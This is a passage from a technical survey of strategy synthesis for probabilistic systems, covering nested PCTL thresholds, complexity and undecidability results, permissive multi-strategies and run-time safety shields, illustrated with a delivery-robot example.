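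The designer has to choose carefully which states the inner bound applies to. If it had to hold in every state the robot reaches, it would also have to hold after a crash, when the probability of "eventually crash" is 1. Only strategies with no risk of a crash could then meet the requirement.

### The safest strategy can fail

When a single threshold limits the risk, a strategy with the minimum risk is always a valid answer if there is one. This is no longer true with nested thresholds, as Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, show with an agent that has two options:

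- Option 1 leads to permanent safety with probability 1/2, and otherwise to a state where the risk is 1/2. The total risk is 1/4.
- Option 2 is a single gamble with a risk of 1/3.

The agent must have a probability of at least 7/12 of never entering a state where its risk is above 5/12. Option 1 leads to such a state half the time, so it fails. Option 2 leads to one only if the gamble goes wrong, which has probability 1/3, so it meets the requirement. The agent must choose the option with the higher total risk, because the requirement limits how often it enters dangerous states as well as how often it has accidents.

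### Why model checking is easy and synthesis is not

A model checker evaluates a nested formula from the inside out. It finds the states where the inner bound holds, labels them, and uses this label like any other, such as "crash". In an MDP, each bound has to hold under every strategy, so the model checker compares the bound with a minimum or maximum probability. The worst strategy for the inner bound may differ from the worst strategy for the outer one. Chen, Han and Lu (2006), in *On the Markovian Randomized Strategy of Controller for Markov Decision Processes*, add that deterministic memoryless strategies attain these extremes, so one algorithm gives the right answer whatever kinds of strategy the designer considers.

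In synthesis, a single strategy must satisfy all the bounds at once. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, identify this as the essential difference between the two problems. Whether the inner bound holds at the robot's junction depends on the strategy and, if the strategy has memory, also on the history. The program therefore cannot label the junction before it finds a strategy.

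Checking a proposed strategy is still easy. A strategy with finite memory turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, where checking a PCTL formula takes polynomial time. The difficulty is in finding the strategy, and it depends on which kinds of strategy the designer allows. Bordais and colleagues give these results for PCTL:

| | Memoryless | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | NP-complete | Highly undecidable |
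| Randomised | Solvable in exponential time (EXPTIME) | Highly undecidable |

The deterministic memoryless case is the simplest, because there are finitely many strategies and a program can try them all.

### Turning the search into arithmetic

There are infinitely many randomised memoryless strategies, so a program cannot try them one by one. Chen and colleagues instead translate "some strategy satisfies the formula" into a statement about real numbers:

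1. For each state s and action a, a variable X(s, a) represents the probability of choosing a in s. These variables lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each state.
2. For each state s and each part ψ of the formula, a variable Y(s, ψ) is 1 if ψ is true in s and 0 if it is false.
3. Equations and inequalities connect the variables. For a probability bound, Y is 1 exactly when the strategy given by the X variables meets the bound.

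The resulting statement contains only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, and the phrases "there is" and "for all". An algorithm can decide the truth of every such statement about the real numbers, although no algorithm can do the same for whole numbers.

Let x be the probability that the robot takes the short route. The nested requirement becomes 0.2x ≤ 0.1, so x is at most 1/2.

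The inequalities are usually harder than this because the same choice can occur several times in a run. If the robot made two deliveries and the total risk could be at most 0.1, the condition would be 1 − (1 − 0.2x)² ≤ 0.1. The largest solution is the irrational number 5 × (1 − √0.9), or about 0.257. Bordais and colleagues note that the general problem is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots is below a given number. The exact complexity of the square-root-sum problem is a longstanding open question.

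Some papers state that the randomised memoryless case can be solved with a polynomial amount of computer memory (PSPACE), which would be a stronger result than EXPTIME. Bordais and colleagues traced this claim to work by Kučera and Stražovský that proves only the exponential-time bound, and found no convincing argument for the stronger one. In *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, Kučera and Stražovský also show that the problem stays decidable when the formula can include long-run averages.

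### What "highly undecidable" means

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. If the answer is yes, running the program will eventually confirm it, but no general method can confirm every no answer. Other problems are harder, such as whether a program stops on every possible input. Logicians rank such problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many alternating layers of "for every number" and "there is a number" it takes to state them.

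A highly undecidable problem lies beyond every level of the hierarchy. If one device could solve the halting problem, a second could solve it for programs using the first, and so on, no device in the series could solve a highly undecidable problem. For synthesis, this means that no program can reliably confirm every case where a strategy exists, or every case where none exists.

In 2006, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* that PCTL synthesis is highly undecidable when strategies may depend on the history. This holds even when formulas use only "always" with probability one, and "eventually" with a probability of exactly one, exactly 5/8 or more than zero.

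Bordais and colleagues prove a related result that makes the source of the difficulty easier to see. They start with a simple kind of computer program that has two counters, which it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such programs can carry out any computation. The proof represents counter values m and n by a single probability in a randomised strategy:

5/6 × 1/2ᵐ × 1/3ⁿ

For m = 2 and n = 1, the probability is 5/72. The formula represents adding one to the first counter by requiring a later choice to have half this probability, 5/144. Other parts of the formula handle the remaining instructions. A suitable strategy exists exactly when the program runs forever, so an algorithm for finding strategies would also solve the halting problem. These formulas compare probabilities with each other, which ordinary PCTL does not allow.

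The problem remains difficult even when the designer has complete control over the system. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, study whether any Markov chain satisfies a given PCTL formula. They prove that this problem is also highly undecidable, settling a question that had been open for 30 years. No program can therefore detect every PCTL requirement that contradicts itself.

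### Limiting the formula instead of the strategy

These results concern the hardest formulas that PCTL can express, but the robot's nested requirement is easy to solve by hand. Researchers have looked for restricted classes of formulas that an algorithm can handle even when strategies have memory.

One option is to allow only the thresholds 0 and 1. Finding a deterministic strategy with memory then takes exponential time, but the designer cannot express a threshold such as 0.1. Another option is to allow only co-safe formulas, which can be shown to be true with a finite amount of evidence. Song, Feng and Zhang (2015) prove that synthesis is decidable for these formulas, even for general strategies. Co-safe formulas can express goals such as reaching a target, but they cannot express "never crash", because no finite part of a run can show that a crash will never happen.

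Bordais and colleagues use window formulas, which put a step limit on every temporal operator, as in "reach a good state within 5 steps with probability at least 0.95". A global window formula requires a window formula to hold in every state the agent can reach. The robot's nested requirement fits this form because a crash can happen only on the step after the junction, so "eventually" can be replaced with "within one step".

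| Strategies | Window formula | Global window formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Randomised, memoryless | Polynomial memory | Polynomial memory |
| Deterministic, with memory | Polynomial memory | Doubly exponential time |
| Randomised, with memory | Exponential memory | Undecidable |

Apart from the NP-complete and undecidable cases, the entries are upper bounds on what an algorithm needs.

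Memory can be essential for global window formulas. In an example from Bordais and colleagues, an agent waits in a state and can try to leave by action a, which works with probability 1/2, or by action b, which works with probability 1/4. Whenever the agent is in this state, its probability of leaving within two steps must be exactly 5/8. Trying a and then b gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, as does trying b and then a. A second condition rules out randomising between the two actions. The agent must therefore alternate between them for as long as it stays in the state, which no memoryless strategy can do.

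### Removing plans that lead nowhere

To solve global window formulas, Bordais and colleagues work with plans that cover only the length of one window:

1. For each state, collect all the plans that satisfy the window formula from there.
2. Remove a plan if one of its possible next states has no plan that agrees with the choices still to come.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If the initial state still has a plan, the agent can follow it for one step, switch to a matching plan, and repeat this forever. If it has none, no strategy satisfies the formula. This is a fixed-point method because it stops when another round of removals would change nothing.

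With deterministic strategies, the number of plans is finite, so the method always ends. For the robot, the short route breaks the inner bound, so only the long route is left at the junction. With randomised strategies, there are infinitely many plans, and the removals may go on for ever. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, and the formula is true only if

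(probability of a now) × (probability of b next) ≥ 1/4

holds at every decision. Considered alone, this inequality allows the probability of b next to be as high as 1. But then the probability of a at that next decision would be 0, and the inequality would fail there. The first round of removals therefore lowers the limit to 3/4. Later rounds lower it to 2/3, 5/8 and 3/5, and it approaches 1/2 without ever getting there. The only strategy that works is to toss a fair coin every time, but the method never finishes finding it.

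The method can still prove that some requirements are impossible. If no strategy satisfies a global window formula that has no strict inequalities and no bounds nested inside its window, the initial state has no plans left after finitely many rounds. If a strategy does exist, the method may run forever without confirming it.

A window also leaves out risks that build up over longer periods. A vehicle could keep its crash probability at 1% in every block of ten steps and still have a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 steps. Designers who care about the whole run need formulas without a step limit.

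### Safety formulas without a step limit

Ohlmann and colleagues keep the unlimited horizon and restrict the formula in other ways. They define continuing PCTL, a smaller fragment of safe PCTL, where finite evidence can show that a formula is false. Its formulas can combine requirements with "and" and nest probability bounds, but they cannot use "or" or "in the next step". The only temporal pattern is that one condition must hold either forever or until a second condition holds as well.

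This excludes the robot's requirement in its original form, because "if at the junction, then" is a hidden "or". A similar requirement does fit:

P≥0.9 [G P≥0.9 [G ¬crash]]

In words, with probability at least 0.9, the robot never enters a state where its risk of crashing is above 0.1.

Their method adds two kinds of information to each state: a lower bound on each probability in the formula, and a yes-or-no value for each part of the formula that is true or false of a state. When the agent acts, it also chooses this information for each possible next state. Two kinds of local check keep everything consistent:

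- A probability bound may have the value "yes" only if the lower bound on its probability is high enough.
- A lower bound may not exceed the average of the lower bounds in the next states. It must be 0 if the condition that has to keep holding has the value "no".

Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if a strategy passes these checks in every state it can reach, it satisfies the whole formula. The checks on the robot's two strategies look like this:

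| | Avoiding a crash, after A / after B | Inner bound holds, after A / after B | Outer probability at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin at the junction | 0.9 / 0.9 | yes / yes | 0.9 |
| Short after A, long after B | 0.8 / 1 | no / yes | 0.5 |

The coin toss meets the outer bound of 0.9, while the rule about the lights does not.

The algorithm finds a strategy using a form of value iteration that stores a set of achievable combinations for each state instead of a single number. It starts with states where the agent can satisfy the relevant conditions forever with certainty, then works backwards. Every combination it finds comes with a strategy that achieves it, and the strategy's memory is the current combination.

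The algorithm is guaranteed to find a strategy if some strategy would still meet the requirement with every threshold made slightly stricter. The robot's "always long" strategy satisfies this condition. If the robot also had to be on time with probability at least 0.6, it would have to use the whole risk limit of 0.1, so the algorithm would no longer be guaranteed to find a strategy. The algorithm stops only when it finds a strategy, so it runs forever if none exists.

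In the experiments, a robot crosses a slippery floor to a goal while avoiding the edges. It should maximise the probability of never entering a state where its chance of staying safe is below 0.6. On a 7 × 7 grid with a wall down the middle, the best strategy uses the right-hand corridor. The average risk of hitting an edge is higher there than in the left-hand corridor, but the robot gets into high-risk positions less often. On a 9 × 10 grid with a gap in the wall, the achievable combinations do not form a convex set, so a weighted average of two of them may be unachievable, unlike in problems where all the thresholds apply only at the start.

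These grids are tiny, and Ohlmann and colleagues had no earlier algorithm to compare theirs with. The 2006 proof by Brázdil and colleagues already covers synthesis for full PCTL with memory and randomness, though Ohlmann and colleagues list it as an open problem. The problem is still open for the whole safe fragment.

### Comparing one set of runs with another

Some requirements compare probabilities from different starting points. Suppose the light the robot sees is confidential, but an observer can count how many deliveries arrive on time. With the coin toss, the on-time probability is 0.6 after either light, so the observer learns nothing about the lights from the count. With "short after A, long after B", the probability is 0.8 after light A and 0.4 after light B, so the observer can soon tell which light is more common.

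PCTL cannot express this requirement, because it compares each probability with a fixed number. Probabilistic hyperproperties are requirements that relate different sets of runs. *Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Andriushchenko, Bartocci and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding strategies that satisfy them. The general problem is undecidable, so the method covers only deterministic memoryless strategies, sometimes with a little memory built into the model.

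Suppose the probability of success from one start must be no higher than from another. The method begins with the set of all candidate strategies:

1. It computes the lowest and highest probability of success from each start.
2. If the highest value from the first start is no higher than the lowest from the second, every candidate works. If the lowest value from the first start is above the highest from the second, none does, and the method discards the whole set.
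3. If the ranges overlap, it checks whether the strategies behind the extreme values already give a solution. If not, it splits the set by restricting the actions in some state and repeats the process on each part.

The method can also require a robot to act the same way in places that look the same to it, or require two strategies to agree wherever an observer is watching.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their method with HyperProb, a tool that translates the whole problem into one large logical formula. On a 244-state model of a timing attack, the new method took less than a second and HyperProb took about nine minutes. The new method also solved all seven maze problems within the one-hour limit, while HyperProb solved two. But on a 20-state model in another benchmark, HyperProb finished in seconds, while the new method split the set of candidates poorly and ran out of time after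 exploring 8% of them.

They also tested privacy in larger mazes, where a robot earns rewards by moving between checkpoints. Two strategies for different secret starting points had to earn almost the same reward. Without memory, no pair could do this and earn anything. One bit of memory made it possible, but increased the number of candidate pairs in the largest maze from about 3 million to 10²⁵. In a test with reward thresholds close to the maximum, the method still covered all of them in eight minutes. Strategies could reach these thresholds, but no pair could also meet the privacy requirements. With two bits of memory, the method could not finish within an hour.

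## Can a whole set of safe strategies be found at once?

A single strategy can stop working when circumstances change. With λ = 0.1, the delivery robot's best strategy is to toss a fair coin to choose between the short and the long route. If the long route closes for repairs, the robot can no longer follow this strategy, and taking the short route every time would raise its crash probability to 0.2. A dispatcher might also want to choose the route for an urgent delivery, but cannot tell from the strategy alone whether that is safe.

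*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that gives the system a set of allowed actions in each state. The system meets its requirement whichever of these actions it takes. Other software, or a person, can then choose among them at run time, for example when one becomes unavailable or another becomes cheaper.

### Multi-strategies

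A deterministic multi-strategy assigns a non-empty set of allowed actions to each state and blocks the rest. A strategy complies with the multi-strategy if it picks only allowed actions. The multi-strategy is sound if every compliant strategy meets the requirement.

A standard model checker can check soundness by deleting the blocked actions from the MDP and comparing the maximum risk in the smaller model with λ. Some deterministic memoryless strategy always attains this maximum, so the guarantee also covers agents that remember the past or choose at random among the allowed actions. The guarantee still holds if an allowed action becomes unavailable, as long as the state has another allowed action.

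Dräger and colleagues work with stochastic games, which are MDPs where an opponent chooses the actions in some states. The opponent represents the environment, and a sound multi-strategy must work however the opponent chooses.

At the robot's junction, the only sound deterministic multi-strategy for λ = 0.1 is to allow just the long route. Allowing both routes is unsafe because the robot could then always take the short one. There is more freedom if the model has a separate junction for each light:

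| Allowed after light A | Allowed after light B | Highest crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| long | long | 0 |
| short, long | long | 0.1 |
| long | short, long | 0.1 |
| short, long | short, long | 0.2 |

The robot may have a free choice after either light, but not after both. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) makes the general point that a set of individually safe strategies can be unsafe, because an agent can combine choices from different strategies. There is therefore often no single largest sound multi-strategy, and the designer has to decide which choices to keep. This conflict does not arise when λ = 0. The designer can then allow every action that leads only to states with minimum risk 0, and no combination of these actions reaches a bad state.

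### Putting a price on blocked actions

Designers express their preferences as penalties. Each action in each state has a penalty ψ(s, a), which the multi-strategy incurs if it blocks that action. The aim is to find a sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty, which Dräger and colleagues define in two ways:

- The static penalty is the sum over all blocked actions in the model.
- The dynamic penalty is the expected sum over a run, counting a state's blocked actions each time the agent visits it. Complying strategies can differ in how often they visit each state, so the definition uses the highest expected sum.

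Suppose that the penalty for blocking any route is 1. In the model with two junctions, blocking the short route only after light B gives a static penalty of 1. The dynamic penalty is 1/2, because the robot sees light B on half of its deliveries. Static penalties suit a designer who wants alternatives everywhere, while dynamic penalties put little weight on states that the agent rarely visits.

The best multi-strategy depends on these penalties. If the penalty for blocking the short route is 3 after light A and 1 after light B, the best solution allows the short route after light A. If the penalties are swapped, it allows that route after light B. Both solutions have a worst-case risk of 0.1, so the safety requirement does not distinguish between them. Dräger and colleagues point out that penalties are mainly useful for comparing multi-strategies and that the totals need not mean anything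 by themselves.

### Allowing an action some of the time

A randomised multi-strategy uses a weighted coin toss to select the set of allowed actions each time the agent enters a state. The agent then chooses freely from that set.

With a single junction, a randomized multi-strategy can allow both routes with probability 1/2 and only the long route otherwise. A robot that takes the short route whenever it is allowed does so on half of its deliveries, so the worst-case crash probability is 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1. The penalty is 1/2, compared with 1 for the best deterministic multi-strategy. The robot can also take the short route less often, so the strategies that comply are exactly the memoryless ones that take it with a probability between 0 and 1/2. These are all the safe memoryless strategies in this model.

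However, if the coin allows only the long route and that route is closed, the robot has no allowed action left.

The designer also has to account for retries. Suppose the junction had a "wait" action that was always allowed. The robot could wait until the coin allowed the short route, and its crash probability would be 0.2. To keep the multi-strategy sound, the designer could block waiting whenever the coin blocks the short route.

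Randomisation helps here because the goal is to keep penalties low as well as meet the safety threshold. But there may be no best randomised multi-strategy when penalties are static. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, an agent can stay or leave, and it must eventually leave with probability one. If the multi-strategy blocks "stay" with any positive probability ε, the agent will eventually leave, and the penalty is only ε. A smaller ε always gives a lower penalty, but ε = 0 would let the agent stay for ever.

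With dynamic penalties, making ε smaller does not reduce the expected total penalty in this example. An agent that stays whenever it can makes 1/ε visits on average, each with an expected penalty of ε, so the expected total is always 1. Dräger and colleagues left open whether a best randomised multi-strategy always exists for dynamic penalties.

### Why the best set is hard to find

Finding the best multi-strategy is NP-hard, unlike finding a single strategy with the minimum risk. Suppose the robot has many possible lights, each with its own junction. Allowing the short route after a light that appears with probability p adds 0.2 × p to the worst-case risk, and the total may be at most 0.1. Blocking the short route after a light incurs that light's penalty. Choosing which penalties to avoid within the risk limit is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding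 a weight limit.

Dräger and colleagues also use the knapsack problem in their proof, which covers both types of penalty for deterministic and randomised multi-strategies. The randomised case with static penalties needs the most care because, in an ordinary knapsack model, a multi-strategy could use randomisation to pack a fraction of an item. They therefore had to design an MDP in which this gives no advantage.

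The problem is NP-complete for deterministic multi-strategies. For randomised ones, it can be solved with a polynomial amount of computer memory, but improving this general bound would also be progress on the square-root-sum problem from the previous section.

### The mixed-integer program

Dräger and colleagues search for multi-strategies with a mixed-integer linear program. They state it for lower bounds on expected reward. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, also give a form for upper bounds on risk. With exact transition probabilities and static penalties, it becomes:

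minimise Σₛ,ₐ ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)), subject to

- Σₐ y(s, a) ≥ 1 in every state s
- x(s) = 1 in every bad state
- x(s) ≥ Σₜ δ(s, a)(t) · x(t) − (1 − y(s, a)) for every other state s and every action a in it
- x(s̄) ≤ λ in the initial state s̄

The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows a in s and 0 if it blocks it. The variable x(s), between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the risk from s under every complying strategy. When y(s, a) = 1, the third constraint keeps x(s) at or above the risk of taking a. When y(s, a) = 0, the right-hand side is at most 0, so the constraint has no effect.

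For the short route at the robot's single junction, the third constraint is

x(junction) ≥ 0.2 − (1 − y(short))

If y(short) = 1, then x(junction) is at least 0.2. This value carries back to the depot, where it exceeds the limit of 0.1. The solver therefore sets y(short) to 0 and allows only the long route.

Lower bounds, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9999, need extra variables to handle loops, as they do in the search for deterministic strategies. For dynamic penalties, the program also has a variable for the expected penalty from each state.

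Randomised multi-strategies cannot be encoded directly as a linear program because the constraints would multiply two unknowns: the probability of allowing a set of actions and the value of what follows. Dräger and colleagues therefore consider only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, for a whole number M. They add states to the model that simulate the random choices, so that a deterministic multi-strategy in the larger model represents a randomised one in the original. Two sets of actions per state are always enough, which limits the size of the larger model. With a large enough M, the penalty can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value.

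The solver usually finds a sound multi-strategy early and then improves it. An engineer who is short of time can stop the solver and use the best one found so far, which is just as safe but may block more actions than necessary.

### Case studies

Dräger and colleagues added the method to PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for stochastic games. The table compares the time for finding one strategy with the time for finding the best deterministic multi-strategy, using the solver Gurobi:

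| Model | Requirement | States | One strategy (seconds) | Multi-strategy (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Use preferred machines with probability at least 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| Stock-monitoring app | Keep expected response time within a limit | 23,137 | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| Local energy network | Deviate from the protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 62,245 | 5.64 | 19.40 |
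| Investor | Earn at least 90% of the maximum expected profit | 21,593 | 2.20 | 208.95 |
| Team formation | Complete a task with probability at least 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.83 | 3.84 |

The app collects share prices from several online sources. Its multi-strategy always offers at least two of them, in case one fails. The investor's multi-strategy blocks only one action in the whole model, because an investor who buys shares immediately can then act freely and still reach the profit target.

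In the energy network, a stricter threshold leads to a higher penalty. The protocol makes households wait for a random time before using power at busy periods, but a selfish user can gain by ignoring the wait. Limiting the probability of this to 0.1 gives a penalty of 52, and limiting it to 0.01 gives a penalty of 186.

Randomised multi-strategies were harder to compute. Each run was limited to five minutes, and the solver often ran out of time before proving its answer was the best. On a version of the app model with 481 states, the penalty fell from 19.13 for the best deterministic multi-strategy to 9.12 with M = 200. With M = 300 the penalty was 17.18, because the finer grid made the program larger and the solver made less progress.

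Huynh and colleagues extend deterministic multi-strategies to models where the designer knows each probability only to within an interval. They maximise the number of allowed actions, which amounts to a static penalty of 1 per blocked action. On an obstacle-avoidance model with 113,036 states, their program took 3.2 seconds and kept 74% of the actions in states with a choice, compared with 24% for a single strategy. A vehicle model with only 567 states took about 43 minutes, but the result kept 97% of the actions.

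### Multi-strategies and the past

These methods run entirely before the system starts, and they need a model of the whole system. If a crash probability in the model changes, the engineer has to check the multi-strategy again and may have to compute a new one.

A multi-strategy also gives the agent the same options in a state regardless of what happened earlier. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for deterministic strategies, a multi-strategy is essentially a memoryless shield. In the robot model with one junction, no multi-strategy can allow the short route only after light A. The designer has to build the memory into the model by splitting the junction in two, which can make the search much slower in larger models.

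*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) represents safe strategies by giving each state a limit on risk instead of a list of actions. Bad states have a limit of 1. A strategy may randomise and use the past, but the average limit of the next states must never exceed the current state's limit. If the initial state's limit is at most λ, every strategy that follows this rule meets the threshold.

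In their example, a robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability. It can take a safe path to a factory or a risky path, on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. The overall probability of getting stuck must be at most 0.25. If both locations have a limit of 0.25, the robot can take the risky path with any probability up to 1/2. If both have a limit of 0, it must always take the safe path. The robot's freedom therefore depends on how the designer sets the limits, much as it depends on the penalties in the other method.

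Baier and colleagues choose the limits with an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve than a mixed-integer one. They start from a known safe strategy and try to leave as many actions open as possible, but their method does not always find the most permissive limits.

Some safe strategies that use memory also break the rule. The limit at the delivery robot's single junction can be at most 0.1, because every run passes through it. The strategy "short after light A, long after light B" exceeds this limit after light A, even though it meets the threshold overall.

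## Can a run-time filter keep any agent below the threshold?

A shield is a component that receives every action the agent proposes and either allows it or replaces it with a safer one. Because a shield follows each delivery as it happens, it can let the delivery robot take the short route only after light A, which a multi-strategy cannot do.

The methods in earlier sections search for a strategy that meets the threshold, whereas a shield can be applied to a strategy from any source, including a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. The designer needs a model of the dangers, but doesn't need to know the agent's goal or how it makes decisions. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that the model can omit anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination. They also warn that the shield cannot protect against a danger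 the model omits.

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes a history and a proposed choice, and returns the choice to execute. A choice is a probability distribution over actions, so an agent that randomizes must submit its probabilities as well as the action it drew. When the shield rejects a choice, it keeps only the safest actions and rescales their probabilities. If the agent gave those actions zero probability, the shield picks among them at random. At the robot's junction, the shield replaces every rejected choice with "long".

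This design is a post-shield, because it acts after the agent has chosen. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted choices before it chooses. Either kind can be turned into the other, and the results below apply to both.

### What a shield should do

A good shield has two properties:

- Safety: whatever strategy the agent follows, the shielded agent reaches a bad state with probability at most λ.
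- Permissiveness: if the agent's own strategy already meets the threshold, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A shield that always substitutes the safest action is safe if any strategy is, and a shield that allows every action is permissive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two properties together, as "correctness" and "minimum interference", for requirements that allow no risk.

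When λ = 0, one simple shield is both safe and permissive. It allows exactly the actions that lead only to states with minimum risk 0, and it is safe because no combination of these actions reaches a bad state. It is also permissive, since any strategy that sometimes takes another action has a positive probability of reaching a bad state and so does not meet the threshold.

This classical shield needs no memory. It allows the robot only the long route. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone flying between buildings in a south-west wind. In some cells next to a building, the wind could blow the drone into the wall whatever the drone does. The shield has to keep the drone out of those cells and out of any cell from which the wind could force it into one.

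The drawback is that the shield blocks an action even if it has only a tiny chance of leading to an accident. In one of Heck and colleagues' experiments, an agent crossed a slippery corridor with a pit, and the classical shield let through only 2% of the agent's choices.

### Judging one step at a time

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more lenient rule. It compares the risk of an action with the lowest risk available in the same state, assuming in both cases that the agent will be as safe as possible afterwards. The shield allows action a if

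δ × (minimum risk after a) ≤ (lowest minimum risk after any action in this state)

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, all actions do. With δ = 1/2, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always allows at least one action, whereas a fixed limit might leave the agent with none in a dangerous state.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so the safety model leaves them out. For one maze, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². To make the calculation feasible, they looked only ten steps ahead, analysed each ghost separately and combined the results. They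 learned how the ghosts move by observing them in smaller mazes.

The table shows averages over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

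With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop them from surrounding Pac-Man. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

In a second test, a robotic forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without hitting other vehicles. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

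These results show that the shield helps agents survive and learn, but not that it enforces a threshold. Jansen and colleagues say that a series of bad choices can still break the safety requirement with high probability. They consider a stricter rule, which would allow an action only if its risk stays below a limit even if the agent makes the riskiest possible choices afterwards. But this rule can prevent the agent from doing anything useful. For the robot with λ = 0.1, it would forbid leaving the depot, because a robot that has left could take the short route and crash with probability 0.2.

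### Why small risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that takes four steps. Each step is either careful, which is safe, or risky, which causes a crash with probability 0.1. The total crash probability may be at most 0.1, so the agent can take at most one risky step.

Suppose the agent proposes a risky second step. A shield without memory can allow it because the remaining risk is only 0.1 if the agent is careful afterwards. But the same is true at every step, so an agent that always proposes the risky action would take it four times and crash with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. To prevent this, the shield has to track whether the agent has already taken a risk.

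Loops make the problem worse. Suppose an agent can either finish its task or continue, and each action has a crash probability of 0.1. If the agent continues without crashing, it returns to the same state. Continuing once and then finishing has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. This is less than twice the lowest risk, so Jansen and colleagues' rule with δ = 1/2 allows the agent to continue, and allows it again each time it returns to that state. An agent that always continues will eventually crash with probability 1. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) uses a similar loop to show that the total risk can come arbitrarily close to 1 under a closely related rule, however strict the rule is, unless it allows only the safest actions.

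Shields of this kind are still in use because they are relatively easy to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one that requires a safe continuation to exist for a certain number of steps. The paper explains that this shield does not account for any risk the agent took before reaching its current state.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

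Remembering the past solves the four-step problem if the agent never randomises, but it is not enough in general. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield is both safe and permissive. The robot is a good example, with λ = 0.1:

1. The strategy "short after light A only" has a crash probability of 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1. It meets the threshold, so a permissive shield must let the robot take the short route after light A.
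2. The strategy "short after light B only" also has a crash probability of 0.1. A permissive shield must therefore let the robot take the short route after light B.
3. Now suppose that the robot follows the strategy "short after both lights". After light A, its history and proposal are exactly the same as in step 1, so the shield has to give the same answer. After light B, they are the same as in step 2.
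4. The shield therefore lets the robot take the short route every time. The crash probability is 0.2, so the shield is not safe.

The argument works for any threshold λ strictly between 0 and 1, given a suitable crash probability c for the short route. Taking that route after one light must be acceptable, so c/2 ≤ λ, and taking it after both must be unacceptable, so c > λ. No such c exists for λ = 0, since c would have to be both zero and positive.

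Giving the shield more memory would not help, because it can only record what happens, and whether a strategy is safe also depends on what the robot would have done otherwise. If the robot sees light A on a delivery, the shield cannot observe what it would have done had it seen light B on the same delivery.

Cano Córdoba proves that a shield can have both properties if the requirement is a rule that every step must obey. Each run then either follows the rule or breaks it. A threshold on the total risk cannot be expressed as such a rule because it concerns all possible runs together.

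Given the theorem, designers must either weaken one of the properties or ask the agent for more information. Heck and colleagues weaken one of the properties. The next section covers shields that ask for more information, by having the agent declare a risk budget in advance.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as safe as possible in every situation that did not arise. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

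incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (minimum risk after choice k − minimum risk before it)

Here hₖ is the history up to the k-th choice, and Pr(hₖ) is its probability under the choices made so far. The shield allows a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most λ minus the minimum risk of the initial state.

For the robot, this limit is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. Taking the short route after light A adds 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the shield allows it. The same calculation applies after light B, so the optimistic shield allows "always short", which has a crash probability of 0.2.

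The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as dangerous as possible in situations that did not arise. Its running total measures how much danger the agent has avoided:

incurred safety = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (maximum risk before choice k − maximum risk after it)

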